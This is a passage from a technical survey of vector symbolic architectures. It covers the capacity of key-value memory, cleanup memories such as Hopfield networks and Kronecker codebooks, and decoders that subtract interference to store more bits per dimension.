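In the second line, the first μN comes from the overlap with v₁ and the rest from the M − 1 unwanted terms. The right value always has the highest score if N − (M − 1)μN is greater than MμN, which means

M < ½ + 1/(2μ)

A coherence of 0.1 allows 5 pairs, and a coherence of 0.01 allows 50. If the queried key has no value, all M terms are unwanted, and no value scores above MμN. A threshold of N(1 + μ)/2 therefore separates filled keys from empty ones without error.

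Explicit codes with low coherence are hard to construct, so Raviv proposes choosing the generators at random. The product of two codewords is another codeword, so every dot product between two codewords equals the sum of the components of a third. A code of a million codewords has about a million overlaps to check instead of 500 billion. The chance that a random linear code exceeds a coherence of μ is at most 2D exp(−μ²N/2), where D here counts all codewords in the full code. The paper omits the factor of 2, which is needed because overlaps can be positive or negative, but the omission hardly changes the required dimension.

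For 100 pairs with 128 possible keys and 1,024 possible values, this gives about 1.35 million dimensions, compared with 2.2 million for unstructured codewords with 100 keys and 1,000 values. The required dimension still grows with M². When the codewords far outnumber the dimensions, the Welch bound keeps μ above about 1/√N, so this argument cannot guarantee more than about √N/2 pairs, or 50 pairs in 10,000 dimensions.

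Actual performance can be much better than the guarantee. Raviv tested sums of bound pairs in 256 dimensions, with 128 codewords in each of two codes. A random code of this size has a coherence of about 0.25, which guarantees recovery of only two pairs. His decoder recovered all the codewords in 99.9% of 1,000 trials with sums of five pairs, and in 97.1% with sums of six.

### Decoding time

Linear codes save storage, since 20 generators can produce a million codewords when needed. They do not speed up an ordinary lookup with a known key, which still compares the unbound vector with every value.

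Linear codes make it much faster to split a single bound vector into its factors. A direct search through unstructured codebooks has to try every combination, whereas with linear codes the factors can be found by solving a system of linear equations over bits. Solving them takes time proportional to N and at most to the cube of the number of generators. In 500 dimensions, with five factors from codes of 128 codewords each, there are about 34 billion combinations. Raviv's program found the factors in 0.14 seconds on a laptop and succeeded in all ten trials.

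Recovering every codeword in a sum still requires a search, but linear codes can shorten it. If a component of the sum equals M, every stored codeword must be +1 there, and if it equals −M, every one must be −1. Each such component gives an equation that can rule out many candidates. The algorithm also fixes signs at some components where the codewords disagree, choosing signs that at least one stored codeword must have. Once it finds a codeword, it subtracts that codeword from the sum and repeats.

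For nine codewords from a code of 262,144 in 1,000 dimensions, the algorithm took 273 seconds on average, compared with 2,570 seconds for an exhaustive search. Both methods succeeded in all ten trials. With 16,384 codewords in 500 dimensions, the times for nine codewords were almost equal, at 75 and 80 seconds, but the algorithm succeeded in 98 of 100 trials and the exhaustive search in 83.

The advantage shrinks as the sum grows, because fewer components have the same sign in every codeword. In 1,000 dimensions, about four components on average have the same sign across nine codewords, but usually none do across 20. The fast method for splitting bound vectors also needs an exact product as input, but unbinding a memory vector leaves crosstalk in the result. Decoding a random linear code from noisy input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

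## Cleanup memory

The cleanup memory replaces the noisy result of unbinding with the most similar codeword. According to Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, it is either a plain matrix that lists the codewords or an associative memory, which is a network that settles from a noisy input into one of its stored patterns.

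### Errors across several steps

A computation often uses one answer as the key for the next lookup. Suppose one memory vector links people to cities and another links cities to countries, each with M = 100 pairs in N = 10,000 dimensions. Looking up a person returns the right city plus 99 noise terms. Multiplying this sum by the second memory vector gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms, only one of which is the right country. The signal-to-noise ratio s falls from 10 to 1, and with 1,000 codewords the answer is right 1.7% of the time. If cleanup first replaces the noisy city with its exact codeword, the second lookup has 100 terms and s is again 10. Without cleanup, s is √(N/M^k) after k lookups.

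When noise gives a distractor the highest score, cleanup returns an exact copy of the distractor's codeword. The next lookup then gives the correct country for the wrong city, with a score as high as a correct answer would get. Errors accumulate across lookups even though noise does not. With 500 pairs in each memory, a single lookup is right 88% of the time, but ten in a row are all right only 28% of the time. A later lookup can reveal the mistake only if the wrong codeword is not a key in the next memory, because then no value scores well above the others.

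Overwriting a stored value also depends on cleanup. To replace the value under key k in a memory vector x, the user retrieves the old value, subtracts the old pair and adds the new one. Without cleanup, the retrieved value is k∘x. For bipolar vectors, binding it to k again gives k∘(k∘x) = x, so the subtraction would erase the entire memory. If cleanup returns the wrong codeword, the old pair stays in the memory, the key now has two values, and the subtracted pair adds more noise.

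In *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this with HRR vectors. They overwrote 30 values one after another and compared every reading with an ordinary table. Accuracy stayed fairly stable with cleanup, even in memories so full that some readings were already wrong, but overwriting was largely ineffective without it. They also tried rounding each component to +1/√N or −1/√N, which takes very little computation, but accuracy fell quickly. Rounding finds the nearest of all 2^N possible sign patterns instead of the nearest codeword. With 100 bipolar pairs, it would get about 46% of the signs wrong.

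### The margin between the two best scores

The scores contain information about reliability that the cleaned-up codeword lacks. Plate's rule uses this information by giving no answer when the two best scores are too close.

Let g be the required margin between the two scores, as a fraction of the right codeword's mean score. The right codeword must now beat every distractor by g, so the probability of a correct and accepted answer is the accuracy integral with s(1 − g) in place of s. A similar integral gives the probability that a distractor wins by the same margin. The results for 400 pairs, 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 codewords are:

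| Margin g | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.8% | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.1% | 23.5% |

A margin of 0.1 catches more than four fifths of the errors. However, well over half of the readings it rejects were correct, so the method is useful only if the system can handle a doubtful answer, such as by keeping both candidates or looking the value up elsewhere.

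The margin is less suited to detecting keys that have no value. With g = 0.2, it still accepts an answer for about 2.5% of these keys and misses almost a quarter of the stored values. In the same memory, a threshold of 0.8 on the highest score has a similar false alarm rate but misses only 16% of the values.

Plate reports ten readings from his simulated sentences. Nine have a correct answer, and it scores highest every time. Requiring a gap of 0.1 between the two best scores would accept seven of these nine. It would reject the agent of "Mark ate the fish" when the key is the general agent vector (0.40 against 0.34), and the agent of the same sentence inside a longer one (0.27 against 0.23). It would also reject the tenth reading, an attempt to extract the object of "John ate", which has none (0.07 against 0.06).

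### Comparing with every codeword

Comparing a noisy N-dimensional vector with all D codewords takes about ND multiplications. In 10,000 dimensions, that is 10 million for 1,000 codewords and 10 billion for a million. Unbinding a bipolar vector takes only N multiplications, so cleanup accounts for nearly all the computation.

The list also takes up most of the storage. A million bipolar codewords of 10,000 components fill 1.25 gigabytes at one bit per component, while the memory vector fits in a few kilobytes. Adding a codeword never damages the others, so only hardware limits the list's size. This limit is separate from the storage capacity of the memory vector. Plate notes that one memory vector holds only a few pairs, whereas the cleanup memory must hold every item the system can produce. A larger list reduces the number of readable pairs only through the logarithmic effect of D on the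 error rate.

Modern hardware computes many dot products at once. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) timed lookups in a scheme with componentwise binding. With 4,096 components, a lookup took 0.07 milliseconds for 100 codewords and 0.18 milliseconds for 10,000. With 40,000 components, the times were 0.07 and 1.19 milliseconds. With 421,875 components, 1,000 codewords took 1.3 milliseconds, but 10,000 codewords, or 4.2 billion numbers, did not fit in memory.

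### Hopfield networks

Several associative memories turn a noisy vector u into a weighted sum of the codewords c₁ to c_D:

output = f(c₁·u) c₁ + f(c₂·u) c₂ + … + f(c_D·u) c_D

*Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, 2025) uses a general formula of this kind to compare cleanup memories. The function f determines how strongly the best match dominates the output. Exhaustive comparison gives the best match a weight of 1 and all others 0.

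Any other choice creates a new kind of crosstalk from codewords in the cleanup memory. The table shows its size for 100 pairs, 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 codewords. Here z is a score divided by its standard deviation, so the right codeword has z = 10 on average, and distractors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column divides the right codeword's weight by the combined noise from the other 999.

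| Function f | Example | Signal to noise in each component |
|---|---|---|
| z | classical Hopfield network, first pass | 0.32 |
| z³ | MINERVA 2, a model of human memory | 8.2 |
| exp(z) | modern Hopfield network | about 260 |
| 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest | exhaustive comparison | no noise |

The classical Hopfield network uses the scores as weights. The weighted sum then equals a fixed N × N matrix times u, where the matrix is the sum of each codeword's outer product with itself. The network can therefore work without a list of codewords. It multiplies the input by the matrix, keeps only the signs and repeats until the result stops changing.

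This superposition of codewords has its own capacity limit, usually estimated at about 0.14N random patterns. In 512 dimensions that is about 70 patterns, far fewer than the 1,024 items in Plate's example. Plate rejected Hopfield networks as probably unsuitable because their capacity is low for the dimension of the vectors. They also take more computation than searching a list, since one pass takes N² multiplications, while comparing u with each of 0.14N listed codewords takes only 0.14N².

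A Hopfield network can also fail because it finds a stored pattern only if the input is close enough to it. In the example with 100 pairs and 1,000 codewords, about 38% of the signs are still wrong after the first pass.

The modern Hopfield network gives each codeword a weight proportional to exp(βc·u), with the weights adding up to 1. The constant β controls how strongly high scores dominate. In the same example, if the right codeword has its mean score, it receives about 12% of the total weight with β = 0.0005, about 93% with β = 0.001, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.002. At 12%, the output is a blend of codewords. As β grows beyond 0.002, the network becomes an exhaustive comparison.

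Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly considered the modern Hopfield network for a version of Lisp in which vectors represent all programs and data. They argue that arbitrary programs need a cleanup memory whose capacity grows exponentially with N, and they know of no other candidate that provides this. Their implementation nevertheless uses HRR vectors with an ordinary lookup table. If the network learns its patterns by gradient descent, new patterns can damage old ones unless the system keeps a backup of everything it has stored. The constant β may also need tuning for each program. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly propose a learning rule that updates mainly the rows closest to the new pattern, but leave open whether it would keep enough capacity.

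They also claim that the network's lookup time grows only as log D. This does not follow from the exponential capacity, which applies to a version that stores every pattern in a separate row and still needs ND multiplications to compute the scores. Training also cannot compress a random codebook without loss, because D random bipolar codewords contain ND independent bits. Storing fewer bits requires codewords that follow a rule, such as a linear code or a pseudo-random generator with a known seed.

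### Sparse distributed memory and spiking neurons

Kanerva's sparse distributed memory spreads each codeword over many storage locations. Each location has a fixed random binary address, and an input activates every location whose address is within a set distance of it. The memory stores a codeword by adding it to counters at the active locations. It reads by summing the counters at the active locations and taking the majority value at each position. The capacity grows with the number of locations, which the designer can choose independently of N. Plate considered this capacity sufficient, but the memory stores only binary vectors, and his codewords have real components.

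This memory also needs a fairly accurate input. Suppose each input activates one location in a thousand. A vector with a quarter of its bits wrong, like the reading from Kanerva's record with three fields, activates only about 5% of the locations that the exact codeword would. With 46% of its bits wrong, as in a reading from 100 pairs, it activates about 0.2% of them, compared with 0.1% for an unrelated vector. Exhaustive comparison easily identifies the codeword from the same reading because it uses all the components at once.

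Stewart, Tang and Eliasmith (2011) built a cleanup memory from spiking neurons, model nerve cells that communicate in brief pulses. Neurons can compute all the scores in parallel. If the strengths of the connections into a group of neurons equal one codeword's components, the group's total input is that codeword's score, its dot product with the noisy vector. A firing threshold then suppresses low scores. This design needs a group of neurons for every codeword, and the best threshold changes with the number of stored pairs.

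### Codebooks with a fast transform

Liu and colleagues reduce the cost of cleanup by constructing the codebook from a rule. Their codewords are the rows of an N × N matrix, where N is a power of two. The construction starts with the number 1 and doubles the matrix repeatedly. If H is the current matrix and θ is an angle, the next one is

| | |
|---|---|
| H cos θ | H sin θ |
| H sin θ | −H cos θ |

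Each doubling uses its own angle. The result is a Kronecker product of 2 × 2 matrices, each combining a rotation with a reflection. The product's rows have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal.

Cleanup needs the dot product of a noisy vector u with every row. Because of the repeated structure, the algorithm can split u into halves a and b and compute two shorter vectors:

a cos θ + b sin θ
a sin θ − b cos θ

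The first contains everything needed to compute the scores of the top N/2 rows, and the second contains the same for the bottom N/2. The algorithm keeps splitting each one, using the next angle each time, until only single numbers remain, which are the N scores.

For example, suppose N is 4, the larger blocks have a cosine of 0.6 and a sine of 0.8, and the smaller blocks have a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6. The first codeword is (0.48, 0.36, 0.64, 0.48), and a noisy version of it might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4). The first step turns the noisy vector into two pairs, (0.86, 0.50) and (−0.02, 0). The second step gives scores of 0.988 and 0.116 from the first pair, and −0.016 and −0.012 from the second. The first score is by far the highest, so cleanup returns the first codeword.

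Each of the log₂ N steps takes about 3N operations. For N = 1,024, the total is about 31,000 operations, compared with about 2.1 million multiplications and additions for the direct method. For N = 32,768, it is about 1.5 million compared with 2.1 billion. Liu and colleagues timed both methods on 30 random vectors at each of 15 sizes up to 32,768. Both methods always chose the same codeword, and the fast method was considerably faster beyond 1,024 dimensions.

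The codebook also needs almost no storage, because 15 angles determine all 32,768 codewords of 32,768 components each. After cleanup finds the best-matching row, the program can rebuild it in about 2N operations.

The same fast method works for Hadamard matrices, an older construction in which every entry is +1 or −1. These matrices correspond to setting all angles to 45°. But the circular convolution of two different rows is often exactly zero, so the rows cannot serve as both keys and values. Even with random keys, Liu and colleagues found that Hadamard rows had a much lower capacity than random codewords. They used angles spread evenly over the circle instead, because they expected the more varied components to behave more like those of HRR vectors.

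To measure capacity, they stored M pairs with random Gaussian keys and required every reading to be correct in all 30 trials. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to N and stayed within a factor of two of the capacity for random codewords. They describe the constant, about 128 dimensions per pair, as large, but much of its size comes from the strict test. For random codewords with N = D = 4,096, the theory predicts that 64 pairs would usually pass and 128 would fail. Exact orthogonality barely helps because it removes only one of the M noise terms, the overlap between a distractor and the wanted value.

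The main restriction is that the codebook can have at most N codewords. A million symbols require N = 1,048,576, about a hundred times as long as a typical memory vector. Cleanup would still take only about 63 million operations, compared with 20 billion for a million random codewords in 10,000 dimensions. The longer vector would also hold more pairs.

| Cleanup memory | Numbers stored | Operations per pass | Largest D |
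|---|---|---|---|
| exhaustive comparison | ND | about ND | limited by hardware |
| classical Hopfield network | N² | about N² | about 0.14N |
| modern Hopfield network, one row per codeword | ND | about ND | limited by hardware |
| Kronecker codebook | log₂ N | about 3N log₂ N | N |

Liu and colleagues tested only random associations, and they note that real data may need a learned mapping onto the fixed codewords. The method also requires real-valued components, which are less convenient for hardware than bipolar ones.

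### Sentences inside sentences

Nested structures can use cleanup at each level. In Plate's example with 512-component vectors, the vector for "Mark ate the fish" is a sum of three terms divided by √3. The vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" has the same form, with the vector for the first sentence bound to its object role.

There are two ways to find out who ate the fish in the longer sentence. The fast way is to unbind both roles in succession and clean up only the final result. The slow way is to extract the embedded sentence, clean it up, and then find its agent.

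| Reading | Best match | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent of the plain sentence | Mark, 0.62 | John, 0.47 | 0.15 |
| agent of the embedded sentence, without intermediate cleanup | Mark, 0.27 | Paul, 0.23 | 0.04 |
| whole embedded sentence | "Mark ate the fish", 0.63 | "John ate", 0.46 | 0.17 |

The fast way gives a lower score because each level divides the signal by √3. The noise stays about the same, since it depends mainly on the length of the vector, which stays near 1. The expected score is 0.58 in the plain sentence and 0.33 in the embedded one. The expected gap between Mark and any other person falls from 0.19 to 0.11, with noise of about 0.05. Any given other person therefore outscores Mark in roughly 1 in 100 random codebooks for the embedded sentence, and about 1 in 100,000 for the plain one. Each extra level would require about three times as many dimensions to keep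 the same reliability.

Intermediate cleanup avoids this loss. After the whole embedded sentence is identified as the best match, with a score of 0.63, the next reading starts from its exact vector, and the agent again scores 0.62 against 0.47. This requires an extra search, and both cleanups have to succeed.

The cleanup memory must already contain the vector for "Mark ate the fish". Plate's list included all six of his sentences as well as the people, objects and roles. If that sentence had been missing, the best match would have been "John ate" at 0.46, and the next step would have given John as the one who ate the fish. The only warning would have been the small gap between 0.46 and the next candidate, the label for eating at 0.43.

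A system cannot list all possible sentences in advance, because even 10 verbs and 1,000 nouns give 10 million combinations of verb, agent and object. Instead, it has to add each embedded sentence to the cleanup memory when it builds the longer sentence that contains it. The memory vector then only has to identify which stored sentence it contains, and the cleanup memory supplies the details.

Plate uses the same approach, called chunking, for long sequences. He divides eight letters into groups of three, two and three, gives each group its own vector, and encodes the sequence as a series of groups. Chunking allows longer sequences than noise would otherwise permit, but each group needs an entry in the cleanup memory. Plate simulated a machine that reads such sequences, using vectors with 1,024 components. The machine cleans up the next item and checks whether it is a letter or a group. If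 it is a group, the machine saves the rest of the sequence on a stack and reads the group first.

Whenever a program creates a pair, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly's Lisp stores both parts in the cleanup memory. Lisp builds lists from nested pairs, so the number of stored vectors grows as the program runs, and each lookup takes longer.

Cleanup can also return a stored structure instead of one of its parts. Kanerva suggested representing a pair as a + Π(b), where Π reorders the components of b, and recovering a by cleaning up the pair directly. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly point out that this fails once the pair itself is in the cleanup memory, because the pair resembles itself more than it resembles a. They solve this by binding each part to its own key, one for left and one for right.

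A Kronecker codebook does not suit intermediate cleanup, because its angles fix every codeword in advance and the vector for a new sentence is almost never one of those codewords. The system could use an unused codeword as a name for the sentence and store the sentence's contents elsewhere. But that codeword would not resemble the vectors for similar sentences, whereas in Plate's simulation the vectors for "Mark ate the fish" and "John ate" have a dot product of 0.81.

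### Separate keys for nested positions

Pence and colleagues avoid intermediate cleanup by giving every nested position its own key. They join the names of all the roles on the path to a value, such as "object of cause, agent of eat", and use the result to seed a random subspace. A codeword consists of p vectors with d components each. To bind it, they remove the part of each vector that lies in the subspace, rescale the remainders to length 1 and take their outer product. The memory is a sum of these products and contains d^p numbers.

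This step loses some of the information in each codeword, so the memory has no unbinding operation. A query instead binds every codeword in the codebook to the same path and compares each result with the memory. For bipolar vectors, this would give the same scores as ordinary unbinding and cleanup, since (k∘x)·w equals x·(k∘w).

In their tests, accuracy was the same for paths of 48 roles as for a single role, and much higher than with ordinary schemes. The table compares the results for 1,000 pairs and 1,000 codewords with the accuracy integral's predictions for ordinary random codewords that have as many components as the memory has numbers.

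| Scheme | Numbers in the memory | Numbers including the codebook | Measured accuracy | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best of 14 ordinary schemes | 4,096 | 4.1 million | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| best of 14 ordinary schemes | 8,100 | 8.1 million | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Pence and colleagues, d = 200, p = 2 | 40,000 | 0.44 million | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The integral predicts all three results, so the higher accuracy comes from a larger memory, not from less crosstalk per pair. Pence and colleagues report that ordinary schemes are slightly more accurate when the memories are the same size. Their scheme saves storage in the codebook, where each codeword takes 400 numbers instead of 40,000. Ordinary schemes could also save this storage by generating random codewords from seeds, but that would take more computation.

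The independence from depth has a similar explanation. The product of several random bipolar keys is itself a random bipolar key, so a memory that gives all its values equal weight can use long paths without extra noise. Plate's embedded agent scored lower mainly because each level of the sentence reduced its weight. Pence and colleagues' memory also has a different format from its codewords, so it cannot serve as a value inside another memory, and a query cannot return an embedded sentence as a unit.

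The method is slower than an ordinary scheme for small codebooks but faster for large ones. When both had a memory of 40,000 numbers, a query with 100 codewords took 0.16 milliseconds with the method and 0.07 with the ordinary scheme. With 10,000 codewords, the times were 0.31 and 1.19 milliseconds. The method needs about three times as many arithmetic operations, but it reads far less data from the computer's memory, and reading that data is the bottleneck for large codebooks.

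## Bits stored per dimension and decoders that subtract interference

Counting stored bits lets us compare memories with different codebooks. A correct choice among 1,000 candidates provides far more information than a correct choice among five, and answers that are only usually right still provide some.

### Bits per answer and in total

The formula of Frady and colleagues for the bits recovered per answer can be rearranged to show what errors cost:

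I = log₂ D − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(D − 1)

where p is the accuracy and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The second term is the cost of not knowing whether the answer is right. The third is the cost of not knowing which other codeword was stored if it is wrong. The information rate is then M × I/N.

The table uses accuracies from the accuracy integral for 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 codewords.

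| Pairs M | Accuracy | Bits per answer | Total bits | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.98% | 9.96 | 1,990 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 95% | 9.2 | 3,680 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 88% | 8.2 | 4,100 | 0.41 |
| 650 | 74% | 6.6 | 4,260 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 47% | 3.7 | 3,700 | 0.37 |
| 2,000 | 17% | 1.1 | 2,100 | 0.21 |

Each added pair contributes bits but reduces the number contributed by every other pair. Going from 400 to 500 pairs adds about 820 bits from the new pairs and loses about 400 from the old ones, so the total rises. Going from 650 to 1,000 adds about 1,300 bits and loses about 1,900, so the total falls. The total peaks near 650 pairs, where a quarter of the answers are wrong.

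A user who needs exact data cannot rely on these answers directly, but could store redundant symbols and use them to correct the errors. In principle, 4,260 bits are enough for about 427 error-free symbols, with the remaining 223 pairs used for redundancy. Without error correction, the same memory holds only about 181 pairs if there must be a 99% chance that all of them are right.

### The rate with separate scoring

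For 27 codewords, Frady and colleagues calculate a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per dimension. According to the integral, this peak occurs at about 1,670 letters in 10,000 dimensions, where one letter in three is decoded incorrectly. The maximum rises with codebook size, to over 0.5 bits per dimension for very large codebooks. In their simulations, the measured information matched the theory and grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, N.

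Plate's approximation implies about 0.11 bits per dimension for 27 codewords and up to 0.15 for larger codebooks. Frady and colleagues' formulas for high accuracy give up to 0.27. These approximations all underestimate accuracy when errors are common, which is when the number of bits stored per dimension peaks.

As the codebook grows, the storage rate approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per dimension. The highest of D noise scores is about √(2 ln D) standard deviations above the mean, so the right codeword usually scores highest once s exceeds this value. Since s = √(N/M), the vector can hold about M = N/(2 ln D) pairs of log₂ D bits each, for a total of N/(2 ln 2) bits. The rate rises slowly toward this limit and is only about 0.46 for a million codewords.

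### Why one vector can carry more

A single bipolar vector has no crosstalk. Its N components can form 2^N patterns, so identifying it can yield up to N bits, or 1 bit per component. Random codewords fall slightly short of this limit because some of them coincide. With 2^N random codewords, Frady and colleagues find that accuracy drops to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A smaller codebook avoids most of these collisions. With 2⁹⁰ codewords of 100 components each, about one reading in 2,000 is wrong, and the rate is 0.90 bits per component.

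Adding a second bipolar vector to the first makes about half of the components zero. The nonzero components show the signs of both vectors, but a zero gives no evidence about the sign of either one by itself. A decoder that reads each vector separately can therefore recover at most half a bit per component for each, or 1 bit per component for the two together.

The sum itself contains more information. Its components are −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives 1.5 bits per component. The extra half bit comes from the zeros, which show where the two vectors have opposite signs. Once the decoder has identified one vector, it can subtract that vector and read the other without noise.

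This gap widens as more vectors share the sum. Separate readings can recover at most 0.93 bits per component in total for three vectors, and this limit falls towards 0.72 for many, while the information in the sum rises to about 4.4 bits per component for 100 vectors. For only 100 dimensions and normally distributed scores, Frady and colleagues calculated lower rates of above 0.5 bits for a few vectors and above 0.2 for larger numbers.

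All the rates so far therefore apply to one kind of decoder, which scores each codeword separately and treats every other pair as noise.

### Subtracting the other pairs

A pair stops being noise once the decoder has identified it. One round of subtraction has three steps:

1. Read the value under every key and clean it up.
2. For each key, bind the answers for all the other keys to those keys again, and subtract these pairs from the memory vector.
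3. Unbind what remains with the key, and clean up again.

The decoder repeats the round until the answers stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. Communications engineers use the same idea, called interference cancellation, to separate signals that share a channel.

The eight-dimensional example with "colour = red" and "shape = circle" shows the effect. The decoder first subtracts its answer for the colour to improve its reading of the shape. The table gives the shape scores if that answer is right (red) and if it is wrong (blue).

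| Subtracted pair | circle | blue | red | square | Squared length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 8 |
| colour∘red (right) | 8 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| colour∘blue (wrong) | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 16 |

Subtracting colour∘red, the correct pair, leaves the exact codeword for circle and widens its margin over blue from 4 to 6. Subtracting colour∘blue by mistake leaves colour∘red in the vector and adds a second noise term, which doubles the squared length of the noise and cuts the margin to 2. The decoder still picks circle here, but with more pairs such mistakes can cause further ones.

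In a larger memory, each correct subtraction removes one unit of noise variance per component, while each wrong one adds about one. If a fraction ε of the M answers is wrong, the remaining noise is therefore that of about 2εM pairs. For 500 pairs, 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 codewords, ε is 12%, so the noise falls to that of about 120 pairs. This raises s from 4.5 to more than 8, and the second reading is almost always correct for every key.

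By this simple count, subtraction helps whenever more than half of the answers are right. The real threshold is higher because the decoder picks a wrong codeword when that codeword happens to resemble the memory vector, so subtracting it also removes some of the signal from the other pairs. For 1,000 codewords in 10,000 dimensions, a rough estimate that includes this effect puts the threshold at about 70% accuracy, which corresponds to just under 700 pairs.

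Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, observed such a threshold in simulations. Subtracting interference extended the range of nearly perfect decoding, but accuracy dropped sharply once the first readings contained too many errors.

To soften this collapse, they also tried subtracting one pair at a time, starting with the most reliable answer, the one with the largest gap between its two highest cosines. The decoder fixes that answer, subtracts its pair, and decodes the rest again. This extended the range of nearly perfect decoding further and made the decline more gradual. However, with M pairs and r rounds per step, it takes up to M(M + 1)r/2 readings, compared with Mr for ordinary subtraction. For 100 pairs and 10 rounds, that is up to 50,500 readings instead of 1,000.

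### Solving for all pairs together

The decoder can also solve for all the values at once. With M known keys and D possible values, there are MD possible bound pairs. Let A be a table with these pairs as its columns, and let z be a list of MD numbers, with a 1 for each stored pair and 0 for every other. Then the memory vector is

x = Az

Decoding means finding z from x and A. If MD is no larger than N, there are at least as many equations as unknowns. With random keys, the columns of A are then usually independent, so ordinary least squares recovers z exactly. With five codewords in 500 dimensions, this works for up to about 100 pairs, whereas separate scoring is 99% accurate only up to about 32 pairs. With 100 codewords, the condition holds only up to five pairs.

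Kleyko and colleagues use a related method called linear regression decoding. It adjusts each codeword's scores for the average overlaps among all the vectors that the memory might contain. There is still one set of scores per key, so reading a single value takes little computation once the adjustment is in place. With 5 codewords, the method clearly beat ordinary scoring, but its advantage shrank as the codebook grew.

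For larger codebooks, there are more unknowns than equations, and many different lists z fit the memory vector. With 50 pairs, 100 codewords and 500 dimensions, there are 5,000 unknowns and only 500 equations. But only 50 of the 5,000 numbers should be nonzero, so the decoder can look for a sparse solution. LASSO regression does this by minimising

‖Az − x‖ + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_MD|)

The first term measures how badly the proposed pairs fit the memory vector. The second penalises nonzero entries, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution rarely consists of exact zeros and ones, so the decoder then picks the largest entry for each key.

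The strongest decoders in the comparison are hybrids. They solve the LASSO problem, try to improve the result by subtraction with regression scores, and build a memory vector from each set of answers. They keep the set whose vector is closer to the actual memory vector x, accept its most reliable answer as final, subtract that pair, and repeat the process on the remaining pairs. Rebuilding the memory vector provides a check that a single reading lacks, because the correct answers reproduce x exactly when the memory has no outside noise.

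### How much the better decoders recover

Kleyko and colleagues compared ten decoders on random symbol sequences stored in 500-dimensional vectors. They encoded each symbol's position by reordering the components of its codeword, which they consider equivalent, for decoding, to binding with random keys. Codebooks had 5, 15 or 100 codewords. Sequences had up to 400 symbols for the smallest codebook and up to 300 for the others. For each length, they averaged the results over 20 random codebooks with 10 sequences each.

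The table compares the best rates, in bits per dimension, with those Hersche and colleagues reached in 2021 using simpler decoders. The figures for separate scoring come from the accuracy integral, which closely matched the simulations.

| Codewords D | Separate scoring | Best rate in 2021 | Best hybrid decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

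The hybrid decoders improved on the earlier record by 17% for the smallest codebook and 110% for the largest. Larger codebooks give higher rates with separate scoring, but lower rates with the better decoders.

With 500 dimensions and 100 codewords, 1.26 bits per dimension is 630 bits in total, which requires at least 95 stored pairs. Separate scoring can read only about 20 pairs at 99% accuracy from a vector of the same size. The two counts are not directly comparable, because some answers may still be wrong at the peak rate.

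The hybrid decoders needed several orders of magnitude more operations per symbol than separate scoring. The gap is even larger when the user wants only one value, because subtraction and joint decoding must process the whole memory to find it. These methods are better suited to unpacking a complete record, such as a received message, than to occasional lookups.

### Noise and clipped components

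External noise removes much of the advantage. Kleyko and colleagues added Gaussian noise to memories storing about half a bit per dimension, or roughly 108, 64 and 38 pairs for the three codebooks. At the highest noise levels, every decoder performed at chance. With the smaller codebooks, separate scoring was the first method to do better than chance as the noise fell. Subtracting one pair at a time based on these scores then did as well as or better than a hybrid decoder. With 100 codewords, the methods differed little until the noise was low.

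They also tested a search that keeps the two best candidates for each symbol instead of one. It did better than ordinary subtraction but slightly worse than the hybrids.

Clipping the components of the memory vector x to a small range saves storage, but subtraction relies on x being an exact sum. With clipped components, it did worse than the scoring method it was based on. The other decoders came close to their full rates once the range was wide enough. When the components could only be −1, 0 or 1, separate scoring and regression scoring worked best.

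### Beyond 1.4 bits

According to the survey by Kleyko and colleagues, the record for random codewords rose from 1.2 bits per component in 2021 to 1.4 bits with the hybrids. Later, *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025) divided the same information rate by the number of bits used to store each component, so a scheme with larger components has to recover more information to match a binary one.

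The 1.4 bits are a result for practical decoders, not a theoretical limit. A component that sums 300 random signs has an entropy of about 5.2 bits, nearly four times as much, and communications theory suggests that decoders could use more of that entropy. In a sparse superposition code, the sender chooses one vector from each of several lists and transmits their sum, so the receiver has the same task as a decoder with known keys. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) proves that the error probability falls exponentially at any rate up to the channel's capacity, even if the vectors' entries are binomial rather than Gaussian.

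But maximum likelihood decoding finds the most probable combination of all the choices. A direct search must compare D^M possible memories, or 10¹⁰⁰ for D = 100 codewords and M = 50 pairs.

Structured codewords can avoid the search. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* builds each codeword from a word in a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code whose words are strings of symbols. Each symbol in the string gets its own block of components, which holds a vector orthogonal to the vectors for all other possible symbols. When several codewords are added, their blocks add separately, so the decoder can count how often each symbol occurs in a block, even with some noise. A second algorithm then uses the structure of the Reed–Solomon code to work out which symbols belong to the same codeword.

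### Resonator networks

So far, the decoder has known all the keys. A harder problem arises when a vector is the product of several unknown codewords, such as

c = a∘b∘d

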